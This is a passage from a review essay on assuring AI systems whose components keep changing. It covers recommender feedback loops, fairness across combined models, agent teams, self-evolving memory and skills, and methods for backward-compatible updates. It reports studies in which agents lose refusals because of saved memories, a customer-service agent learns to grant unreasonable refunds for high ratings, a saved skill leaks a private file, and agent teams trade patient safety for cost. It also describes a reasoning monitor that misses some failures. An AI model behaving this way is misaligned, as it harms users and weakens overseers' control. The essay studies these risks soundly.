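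Their repair passes information from the ranker to the nominators. Whenever a nominator's estimate for the item it has just nominated is less certain than the ranker's, the nominator adopts the ranker's estimate and uncertainty for that item and changes its other beliefs as little as possible. This takes about three extra lines of code. With the repair, more training for the ranker helped the system instead of hurting it. However, the tests used the small artificial problem above, in which the nominators could represent items as well as the ranker could.

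Hron and colleagues (2021) propose a different repair, in which the system learns how to divide the items between nominators. They train the nominators together with a gate that gives each one more weight on the items it predicts well, so that each becomes a specialist. On the Amazon data, this usually found more of the relevant items than a random division, and a larger share of its top five suggestions were relevant. It did worse in some tests with little training data. Joint training also gives up some of the independence that made separate modules convenient. Hron and colleagues had no access to a production system, which they list as a major limitation.

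### Simulated users who grow more alike

The training data also depend on what earlier versions of the system showed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived at each of 100 steps, and each user chose one item per step. The recommender trained once, halfway through, in one version of the simulation and at every step after the tenth, on all the data so far, in the other.

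To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and five were the same, they chose 15 different items between them, so the result is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared the users' overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender based on everyone's actual tastes, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway.

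When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated training, every recommender except one that chose at random made users more similar than was ideal, and the excess kept growing. Items did not suit users correspondingly better, and the users whom the system served worst were generally those it had made most similar to their neighbours. Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description, ran 400 trials for each recommender, and found the same pattern.

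Chaney and colleagues kept every user's tastes fixed, so changing preferences can't explain the result. The recommender treated the effects of its own suggestions as evidence of what users liked. They also point out that when a team compares two recommenders on recorded behaviour, the data favour the one more similar to the recommender in use at the time. A new module can therefore pass or fail partly because of how closely it resembles the old one.

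In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item rises or falls slightly each time the item appears, depending on whether the user clicks. Suppose a click raises interest by 0.01 and not clicking lowers it by 0.01. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average, which makes the next click more likely. At −1, interest falls at the same average rate. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually rise or fall without limit.

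Users' interests become extreme even if the system recommends at random, only much more slowly. In 5,000-step simulations, interests became extreme faster when the recommender knew more about the user. Except under random recommendations, users soon saw little besides the five items that reinforced their interest most. Exploration can slow the shift toward extreme interests, but it can also speed it up by helping the system discover which items are most reinforcing. A steady supply of new items is a more reliable remedy, because the system can then limit how often it shows each one. But the whole result depends on the simulation's rule for how interest changes, which was not fitted to data from real people.

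In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based their simulations on real purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They retrained eight kinds of recommender every month for two simulated years and varied how often people followed the suggestions instead of choosing for themselves.

At the end of the two years, people who followed suggestions more often had usually spread their choices more evenly. On the Amazon data, however, the whole group's purchases became concentrated on fewer products. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for products, which is 0 when all sell equally and approaches 1 when a few take nearly everything, was 0.71 if nobody followed suggestions and 0.95 if everybody always did. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) had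 reported the same combination of broader individual purchases and narrower collective demand. Similarity between users more than doubled for three of the eight recommenders on the Amazon data, but rose by at most about 15% for any of them on Last.fm. Homogenisation is therefore not an automatic result of retraining, although Chaney and colleagues' results alone might suggest that it is.

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each setting over time and found that individual variety declined month after month under every recommender. They attribute this to the feedback loop, but they report the decline at every rate of following suggestions, and the rates they tested included zero, when the recommender influences nobody. The simulated users may have narrowed their choices without the recommender's influence, since 80% of the items they considered were either generally popular or their own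 old favourites. The concentration of demand on Amazon is better evidence against the recommenders because it grew with their influence. It also levelled off, as one would expect if the system were approaching a performatively stable point.

### A campaign that taught the algorithm

In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to persuade people to go to bed, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late. For a week, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

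Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. The recommender had seldom shown some of these users any celebrity videos, so it had no way to learn that they would enjoy them. The campaign provided data on how they responded, and afterwards the system recommended more such videos.

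If they are right, the recommender had been stuck much like the nominator in the deadlock, and a system can fail to learn about whatever it doesn't show, as happened in the simulations. The experiment also supports the warning from Jiang and colleagues that exploration can reveal what keeps people watching. A test of the campaign would have missed this effect if it had frozen the recommender or ended with the campaign.

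The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign increased use, but less certain why. People who discovered a celebrity they liked might have looked for more videos themselves, and the recommender would then have followed their change in habits. Luo and colleagues show that the mix of recommendations shifted in the direction they predicted, but either explanation could account for that shift. A third group could have separated the two explanations if it had received the same boosted videos while the platform excluded its responses that week from the recommender's training. Any lasting increase in that group would have come from a change in the people rather than in the algorithm.

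In ordinary platform experiments, rankers can also affect each other through shared training data. A company that tests a new ranker on some users and keeps the old one for the rest often trains both on everyone's data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) points out that each ranker then learns partly from behaviour that the other produced. The test therefore compares two rankers trained on mixed data, and after a full release the new ranker will train on data that was not used to train either of them. This problem can arise even if users' tastes never change. Si proposes estimating how likely each record is to come from the old or the new ranker's users and weighting it accordingly in training. In simulations, this reduced the error in the comparison.

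Industry experience is more reassuring than the simulations about whether short tests correctly indicate the direction of long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely switches between positive and negative over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is compatible with the simulated homogenisation because the experts were discussing business outcomes such as daily active users, and a platform could keep its users while they all came to watch the same things. The experts also considered one change at a time and explicitly excluded the combined effect of many changes over months.

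Findings on what users see and do conflict more sharply. Barlacchi and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations broadened people's choices and others in which they narrowed them. They also cite a large study that found no short-term effect on political attitudes, and another that found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. Audits that follow such chains from outside can measure exposure to harmful material directly, which few other methods do. But an auditor who sees only the finished list can't tell whether a nominator, the ranker or a filter put an item there. Audits that use automated accounts also can't show how many real people would have followed the chain. Jiang and colleagues mention a 2015 study of Facebook that separated the effect of people's own choices from that of the algorithm, and found that people's choices did more to create echo chambers.

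### Fair parts and unfair combinations

Fairness is the best-studied safety property that can hold for each component of a recommender but fail for the whole system. Fairness results are also easier to interpret, because they follow from how scores or decisions combine and don't depend on how users respond.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a definition of individual fairness in which each task has a distance D(u, v) between people u and v, which is zero if they are equally suitable. A randomised classifier is fair if its probabilities of selecting them, p_u and p_v, satisfy |p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

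Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for a technical job, and the employer's algorithm bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8, which is fair. A grocery service bids for Anna with probability 0.9 and for Ben with probability 0.1 because she often buys groceries online and he doesn't, which is also fair. There is one advertising slot, and the grocery service always outbids the employer, so each of them can see the job advertisement only if the grocery service doesn't bid. Anna's chance of seeing it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

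Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks that distinguish between people in a nontrivial way, some pair of fair classifiers becomes unfair in combination, whatever rule decides between competing bids. They think this happens often in practice, and cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because other advertisers were competing for some groups' attention.

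They also propose a fix that leaves both classifiers unchanged. The platform first picks an advertiser at random, regardless of who the person is, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If both advertisers are equally likely to be picked, Anna and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, more slots stay empty. Ben's slot is filled 45% of the time instead of 82%, so a platform that earns its money from advertising has a reason to reject the fix.

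Rankings can go wrong even without competing advertisers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bookshop that multiplies each book's predicted chance of a click by its predicted rating:

| Score | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

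Ranking the books by either score alone puts one from each group in the top two, but ranking them by the product of the two scores puts two books by white authors there. The groups have the same average on each score, but the books by non-white authors do very well on one score and badly on the other, and uneven scores have a lower product than even scores with the same total.

The example also suggests when fairness in the components carries over to the combined score. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Wang and colleagues prove that if these logarithms and their sums are distributed symmetrically within each group, then groups with equal medians on each component also have equal medians on the combined score. This is because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean.

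They then examined a large production recommender that combined a click prediction with two predictions of user satisfaction. They measured how often the system ranked a clicked item from one group above an unclicked item from the other. It did so 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from the first group and 74.1% when it came from the second, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. They simulated a fair version of each component by adjusting its scores in recorded data, and later retrained the real components with a penalty for unfairness.

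| Components corrected | Gap with adjusted scores | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | – |
| Click | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The two columns come from slightly different data, so only the pattern is comparable. No single correction was enough, but correcting every component separately removed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the components' scores being correlated, unlike those in the bookshop example. Component-level work was well worth doing here, but it didn't guarantee that the system would have no gap. With adjusted scores, each component had a gap of exactly zero, while the system had a gap of 0.022.

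In one case from their artificial data, the components' scores were negatively correlated in one group, and the gap in how prominently the two groups appeared started at 0.540. Equalising the average and spread of the groups' scores on the second component alone reduced the gap to 0.153, but doing so on both components reduced it only to 0.390. A team that judged each correction separately would have approved both and lost more than half of the improvement.

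All of these failures can occur with parts that don't change, so a test of the combined system before release could find them. Retraining could make them worse. If people like Anna seldom see the job advertisement, the employer's model gets few clicks from them and may come to predict that they aren't interested. Wang and colleagues report one gap for each version of the recommender and don't measure it again after further training, so their study can't show whether the repaired system stayed fair.

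### Filters and rankers

Most platforms also use moderation filters, which are learned classifiers that remove or demote harmful posts. A filter and a ranker can affect each other's training data even if separate teams build them. The ranker learns from clicks on posts that the filter lets through, and if the filter learns from users' reports, those reports are about posts that the ranker showed.

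Suppose people upload 100,000 harmful videos a month and the filter removes 99% of them. The ranker shows each of the remaining 1,000 videos 100 times, for 100,000 views in total. It then learns that these videos attract clicks, and shows each one 1,000 times. Views of harmful videos rise to a million, the same number as if the ranker had not changed and the filter had removed only 90%. The filter still scores 99% on its own test, which counts videos rather than views.

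The filter's next update could correct this, since more views should bring more reports of the videos it missed. But hardly anyone reports the kinds of video that the filter already blocks. If the team trains the new version only on recent reports, it could stop blocking those kinds, and the ranker would then learn to promote them. The two modules might stabilize or keep cycling, depending on how quickly each one retrains and how long the filter's team keeps old examples.

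The evidence that Sigerson and colleagues collected bears on this only indirectly. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranker with fewer quality terms, which are scores that demote things such as clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube, by contrast, demoted videos that a classifier had labelled trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Changes to quality signals were one of the few cases in which the experts expected short and long tests to give different results.

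These results suggest that a safety team relying on a month-long test of clicks or viewing time might remove a filter that the platform would later want back. But they don't show that filters and rankers learn from each other. People may tire of clickbait and visit less often, which would produce the same reversal even if both modules were frozen. The published figures also don't measure how much harmful material people saw. A platform could test whether co-adaptation matters by splitting users into four groups, with only the filter retraining, only the ranker, both or neither, and keeping each group's training data separate. If exposure to harmful posts rose only in the group where both were retraining, users' own behavior would be an unlikely explanation.

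## Evidence from agents built from several language models

Platforms rarely retrain a filter and a ranker separately as an experiment. Agents built from language models are easier to study because researchers can copy the whole system, erase its memory, and repeat a task dozens of times.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent built from several language models to handle complaints. One language model, the planner, divides each complaint into steps. A retriever fetches the shop's rules and the customer's orders, and a memory supplies notes from earlier cases. Other language models, the workers, use tools to check payments and issue refunds. A judging model then scores the reply. The modules may share weights. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes systems in which a planner decides which agent acts next, and the agents are either one model with different prompts or models with separate weights.

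Every part of this stack can change. Joint reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of several modules based on the quality of the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the modules that rewrite search queries, rank the results and write the answer all learn this way, while the retriever stays fixed. Automatic prompt tuning rewrites a module's instructions without changing its weights. The memory grows with every case. A model's supplier may also replace it without telling the shop, and if the planner, the workers and the judge all use that model, they all change at the same time.

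### Teams that interact without adapting

A team of language models can be less safe than a single model even if no part of the team is learning. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The study covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations.

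In one job, the agents built a classifier to select which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could meet the safety target or the budget but not both.

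The teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the classifier was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, building a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The result on one job could not have been predicted by testing the model alone or by testing the team on the other job.

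Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder handles its own part and none checks the whole. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete classifier, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. After they accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. Because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, the evidence is not conclusive. On the recommender, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

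The interventions are better evidence because the researchers assigned them. Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help. Teams did best when one coder was safety lead, with authority to edit any file, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis job, and close to it on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6.

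*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and compete for something they share. Across 77 scenarios, it compared a coordinator, one agent serving everybody, with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a budget for running a language model. In another, programmers' agents had to get corrections into shared software before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, where success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for whoever lost a place.

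| Share of the best possible result | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Shared software | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking in which one person had made a particular request. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the message in its context (the text a model can see when it acts) in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The researchers then reran the failed cases and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block.

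Most of these scores measure coordination, though nine of the assistant scenarios involved safety, such as a meal that had to fit a medication schedule. The remedies also differed by setting. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, and stricter booking instructions raised their success to 95.3%.

The agents in both studies interact but don't adapt in any lasting way. They respond to each other's messages and files during a run, but each run starts afresh with the same weights. Freezing every module would therefore change nothing, and testing the assembled team can reveal the failure, as it did in both studies. The studies are strong evidence against judging a team by its individual members, and Spera's theorem about combined capabilities supports the same conclusion. However, the studies are not evidence about co-adaptation.

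The results suggest that a supplier's update could widen the gap between a team of agents and a single agent, even if the team's roles, prompts and tools stay the same. On the sepsis task, moving from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would increase that gap from 1 point to 36.

Even thorough tests of individual agents can miss problems that arise when the agents act together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each chose between services with limited capacity. Sometimes all nine had the same number in their prompts, and sometimes each had a different one, but the full set of prompts across all groups was the same in both arrangements. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both arrangements, yet the groups' results differed markedly. The results depended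 on whether the agents made the same choice at the same time, just as the safety of a system with two detectors depends on whether both miss the same pedestrians.

### Agents that change their own memory

Memory lets a stack change without anybody retraining a model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement with unintended harmful results. In one of its experiments, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

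In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer prompts simply distract a model or whether something harmful had slipped into the memory. They filled the memory only with experience from harmless tasks, then asked the agents to do harmful things in a web browser. As a control, they removed the memories and made the instructions longer by the same amount.

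| Harmful tasks carried out | No memory | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control results are close to the original ones, so the content of the memories must be the cause. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories show how to complete tasks but never when to decline them. Retrieving more of them made the agents less safe. Adding memories of refusals helped, but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

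Testing each component separately would not have revealed the problem in these experiments. The coding model had scored almost perfectly on its own test, and the browsing agents' memories came only from harmless work. But the weights stayed fixed while the memory grew, so this resembles a single model retrained on its own outputs more than two modules adapting to each other. Freezing the memory doesn't restore safety. In another version of the browser experiment, where the memory was complete before testing began, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 37% to 50%. Engineers could find the problem by testing the model together with its memory, as long as they repeated the test as the memory grew.

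It is hard to say how often they would have to repeat it. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. An engineer who tested the agent after round 50 would have approved it. This was one simulation with ten test questions, so it shows that such a jump can happen but not how common it is.

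### Agents that write their own tools and procedures

Some agents save programs as well as notes. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse that tool where security mattered. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. This total consists of 34.5% in which the tool had a vulnerability and 31.0% in which the tool was secure but the agent used it without a precaution that the new situation required. Even a perfect review of every tool would therefore miss almost half of the failures.

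In another example, an agent wrote a tool that finds personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the ages and postcodes left behind could still identify patients.

A workflow can also become unsafe even when each step seems safe. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems. The program selected one that produces three solutions separately and then chooses among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the researchers found that the choosing step could favour a more detailed solution that was also more harmful. A rough calculation suggests that the arrangement alone could account for most of the drop. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three refuse only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. Attempts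 at the same request are probably not independent, but refusals could still have fallen without any single call becoming less cautious. Testing the finished workflow would show the problem.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, traced harm from one task to another by erasing everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved procedures, or skills. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic step that sends private settings files to a team's server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard setup. The agent follows the saved procedure and sends a private file to an outside address. Without the saved skill, it handles the same request safely.

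All 21 combinations of agent and learning method in the study saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. However, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the study doesn't show whether harmless practice alone would have the same effect. The study also differs from the browser experiment in the requests used at the end. Mao and colleagues used harmless requests, whereas Zhao and colleagues used harmful ones that the agent should have refused.

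The closest evidence on prompt tuning comes from agents that rewrite their own standing instructions. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let personal assistants revise either their instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary feedback, and paired each one with an assistant that could not change. The assistants that could revise themselves failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for those that could not.

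Even this gap may be larger than the one in ordinary use, because the benchmark's software kept revising the tasks to find some that only the changing assistant failed. The paper's most dramatic comparison, in which changing assistants failed 316 of 720 tests and unchanging ones failed none, comes from tasks selected this way. On those tasks, assistants with rewritten instructions failed 39% of tests and those with rewritten tools failed 56%. The failures with rewritten instructions often occurred because an assistant had written a rule for one task about what to do "always" or by default, and that rule later took priority over its original safety rules.

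### Models trained together

Joint reinforcement learning comes closest to full co-adaptation, because the modules learn from each other's behaviour. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small language model to plan routes across a grid. One used tools such as a search program, and the other checked the results and gave the final moves. A single untrained model solved 5% of the problems. Training the two copies separately raised their individual scores to 11% and 14.5%, but together they solved only 16%. Training them together raised the pair's score to 96%. Swapping the jointly trained models' roles then reduced it to 6%.

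The swap shows that each model had specialised, but not that the pair had invented a private convention. It gave each model the job the other was trained for, which is a much harsher change than replacing one planner with another. In the main results, one model playing both roles also solved 96%, so success didn't require two separate networks with a private convention.

In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a change closer to an ordinary upgrade. They trained three models of different sizes to solve problems together, then replaced the smallest with a larger and newer one. The team's score on a hard mathematics contest immediately fell by 18% and recovered only gradually. In another version, they first trained the new model to stay close to the old model's responses in 500 samples of the team's conversation. This largely removed the drop, and the team ended with a much higher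 score. As with the translators for driving encoders, a short adjustment at the interface worked better than leaving the rest of the team to relearn.

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues explain how separate updates can undermine each other. Suppose agents A, B and C train in turn on conversations that the team recorded at the start. B learns to work with the old A, which no longer exists, and C learns to work with the old A and the old B. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 such outdated pairings, or 3 for three agents and 28 for eight. Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on the team's improvement from a round of training. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the square of n if the agents learn from old conversations, but only in proportion to n if the team records new ones after each update. The proof covers agents that take turns speaking.

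Their experiments are consistent with this. A team of eight small models solved 87.9% of a set of mathematics problems when it recorded new conversations after each update, and 58.7% when it did not. For a team of three larger models, the new recordings added about 11% to the text that training had to process. The difference in accuracy is the best evidence here that co-adaptation itself can cause a loss, since each update can look like an improvement when measured on the old data. But like the route-planning study, these experiments measure task success, not safety.

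A judge and the model it scores could drift in a similar way. Suppose the judge sometimes accepts invented references. The model learns to invent more of them because they earn good scores. If the developers then retrain the judge on answers it has accepted, the new judge will accept invented references even more often, and scores will rise while accuracy falls.

None of these experiments retrained a judge on the answers it had scored, so they can't show whether this happens in practice. The jointly trained models learned from outside checks instead. In the coding tasks of *Stronger-MAS*, one agent writes programs and another writes tests for them, and they stop when the program and tests agree. A wrong program and a wrong test could agree, so training scores the programs with reference tests, and scores the tests by whether a correct reference program passes them.

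Human labels can provide a similar fixed reference. For the study of saved skills, three annotators labelled 450 recorded runs, and a judging model from outside the original evaluation agreed with the majority label on 93.56% of them. A team could rerun its judge on a fixed set of labelled runs after every update and treat falling agreement as a sign of drift.

### Is text a more forgiving interface?

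There is a good argument that stacks which communicate in words should tolerate change better than stacks which exchange numbers. The meaning of a learned vector depends on the training run that produced it, whereas all the models learn what words mean from a huge shared body of human writing. A new planner can therefore read an old planner's notes and ask when a message is unclear. People can read the messages too.

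The replacement experiments give this some support. The car in Li and colleagues' study lost almost two thirds of its driving score after receiving a new encoder of the same design. The mathematics team lost 18% after receiving a model of a different size and generation, and it recovered without a translator. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly, but the language models could evidently still work together.

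Readable text also helps people and programs find faults. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent replies. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from rewritten instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from rewritten tools, because a fault in a tool's code could be absent from the reasoning.

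The same tolerance can make safety problems harder to detect. A vector that doesn't fit makes the car drive badly, so a single test reveals the problem, but a language model badly influenced by a note still produces a fluent answer and may even do its job better. On the tasks that Das and colleagues selected, the assistants that rewrote themselves completed 47.2% and the others 35.7%, so a developer who tracked only task completion would have seen the change as an improvement.

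Words also leave out physical details. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked household robots' plans against safety rules, first as written plans and then in simulation. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, 89.9% of the written plans were safe, but only 67.3% of the simulated tests were. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gap does not exactly measure what the plans missed. For example, a written plan to put a phone on the kitchen counter can satisfy every rule, but the robot may still put the phone where it will get wet.

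The most serious difficulty for assurance is that nobody knows how to write the contract. The crosswind controller's contract only had to state a range of sensor readings, but a comparable contract for a language model would have to describe which notes the model can read without weakening its refusals. Requiring that the notes contain nothing harmful is not enough, because refusals weakened in the browser experiment even though every memory came from a harmless task.

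## Technical methods for assuring systems whose parts keep changing

When nobody can write a contract for a module, a team can still hold other things fixed. The strictest option is to freeze the whole stack. It can instead preserve only the answers that a module already gets right, or only the range of values that crosses an interface. If the modules need more freedom, the team can check its assumptions while the system runs, limit the pace of retraining, or repeat a fixed set of tests on the assembled system. These methods are listed roughly in order of how much change they allow, and those that allow more guarantee less.

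### Freezing the whole stack

To freeze a stack, the team records the exact version of every module, the confidence thresholds and the code that connects the modules. For language-model agents, it also records the prompts, tools and saved memory. The team tests this combination, gives it a single version number, and allows only that combination to run. If a release goes wrong, the team restores the whole previous combination instead of a single module.

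When a team freezes every module between releases, the test results apply to exactly the software in use, and the modules can't adapt to each other. But even a small repair then requires a new release and new tests, so no module can be updated until the slowest one is ready. A team that rents a model may be unable to freeze it at all, because the supplier can withdraw the old version.

Freezing a model also doesn't stop its environment from changing in response to it. The bank in the earlier example would still cause extra defaults with a frozen model. Other drivers may discover that a robotaxi always gives way and start cutting in front of it, so its inputs drift from the test data. The team will probably train the next release on records from this one, so the feedback loop continues in larger, less frequent steps.

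Switching from one release to the next carries its own risks. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, gives specifications version numbers too and sets out what a safe transition requires. The new version must be able to use the state the old one leaves behind, and its assumptions must be consistent with one another. It must also keep the required capabilities, honour unfinished obligations and come with matching checks. For example, a shop's new agent has to know about a refund that the old agent promised. Gopinath adds that a record of the change identifies the version but doesn't prove that the change preserved safety.

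### Updates that keep the old successes

A less strict method is to let a module change while trying to preserve its correct answers. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of test cases that are negative flips. A detector that improves from 900 to 940 correct answers on 1,000 pictures may have corrected 40 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 90 and made 50 new ones.

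Retraining a model can change which cases it gets wrong even when neither the data nor the design changes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same 6,000 records, varying only the random choices made in training. The models were about 70.5% accurate, but on average the second failed on 5.5% of the cases the first got right, and about 22% of the second model's errors were new.

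Srivastava and colleagues also showed how such flips can harm a downstream module. They trained a character reader on a larger but noisier dataset, in which people had often confused similar characters. Its overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. A fraud check that looks for fake company names such as "Nlke" relies on telling similar characters apart. They calculated that the chance of misreading that name rose from 55% to 86.4%.

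One remedy is to make new mistakes more expensive during training. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed the loss

L_c = L + λ · 1[the old model was right] · L,

where L is the ordinary loss and the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With λ = 4, an error on a case that the old model got right counts five times as much as any other error. Without this penalty, one model that predicted deaths in hospital kept only 40% of its predecessor's correct answers, although it was better overall. That was a drastic update, from 200 training examples to 5,000. As λ increased, the models at first became more compatible at little cost in accuracy, but further gains cost more.

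*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off for image classifiers learning additional classes. Its method gives the new classes a bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly. It also trains the network to copy correct answers from the old model and from a new model trained in the ordinary way. The results below are for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

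| Training method | Error on old classes | Error on all classes | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Copying the old model's correct answers | 27.98% | 34.70% | 7.55% |
| Copying a group of models | 27.28% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Ricci and colleagues' method | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |

The method removed a third of the negative flips and left the overall error about the same. But the error on the old classes fell by almost four points, so the network must have made more mistakes on the new ones. A team that added electric scooters to a detector this way might keep it accurate on pedestrians by making it worse at recognising scooters.

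Averaging the weights of the old and new networks takes less compute. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that this method gives up to three times fewer negative flips in text classifiers while preserving the new model's accuracy gain. Most methods for training compatible models also use the old model as a reference. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) points out that this is increasingly difficult because companies keep their weights secret and large models are expensive to train.

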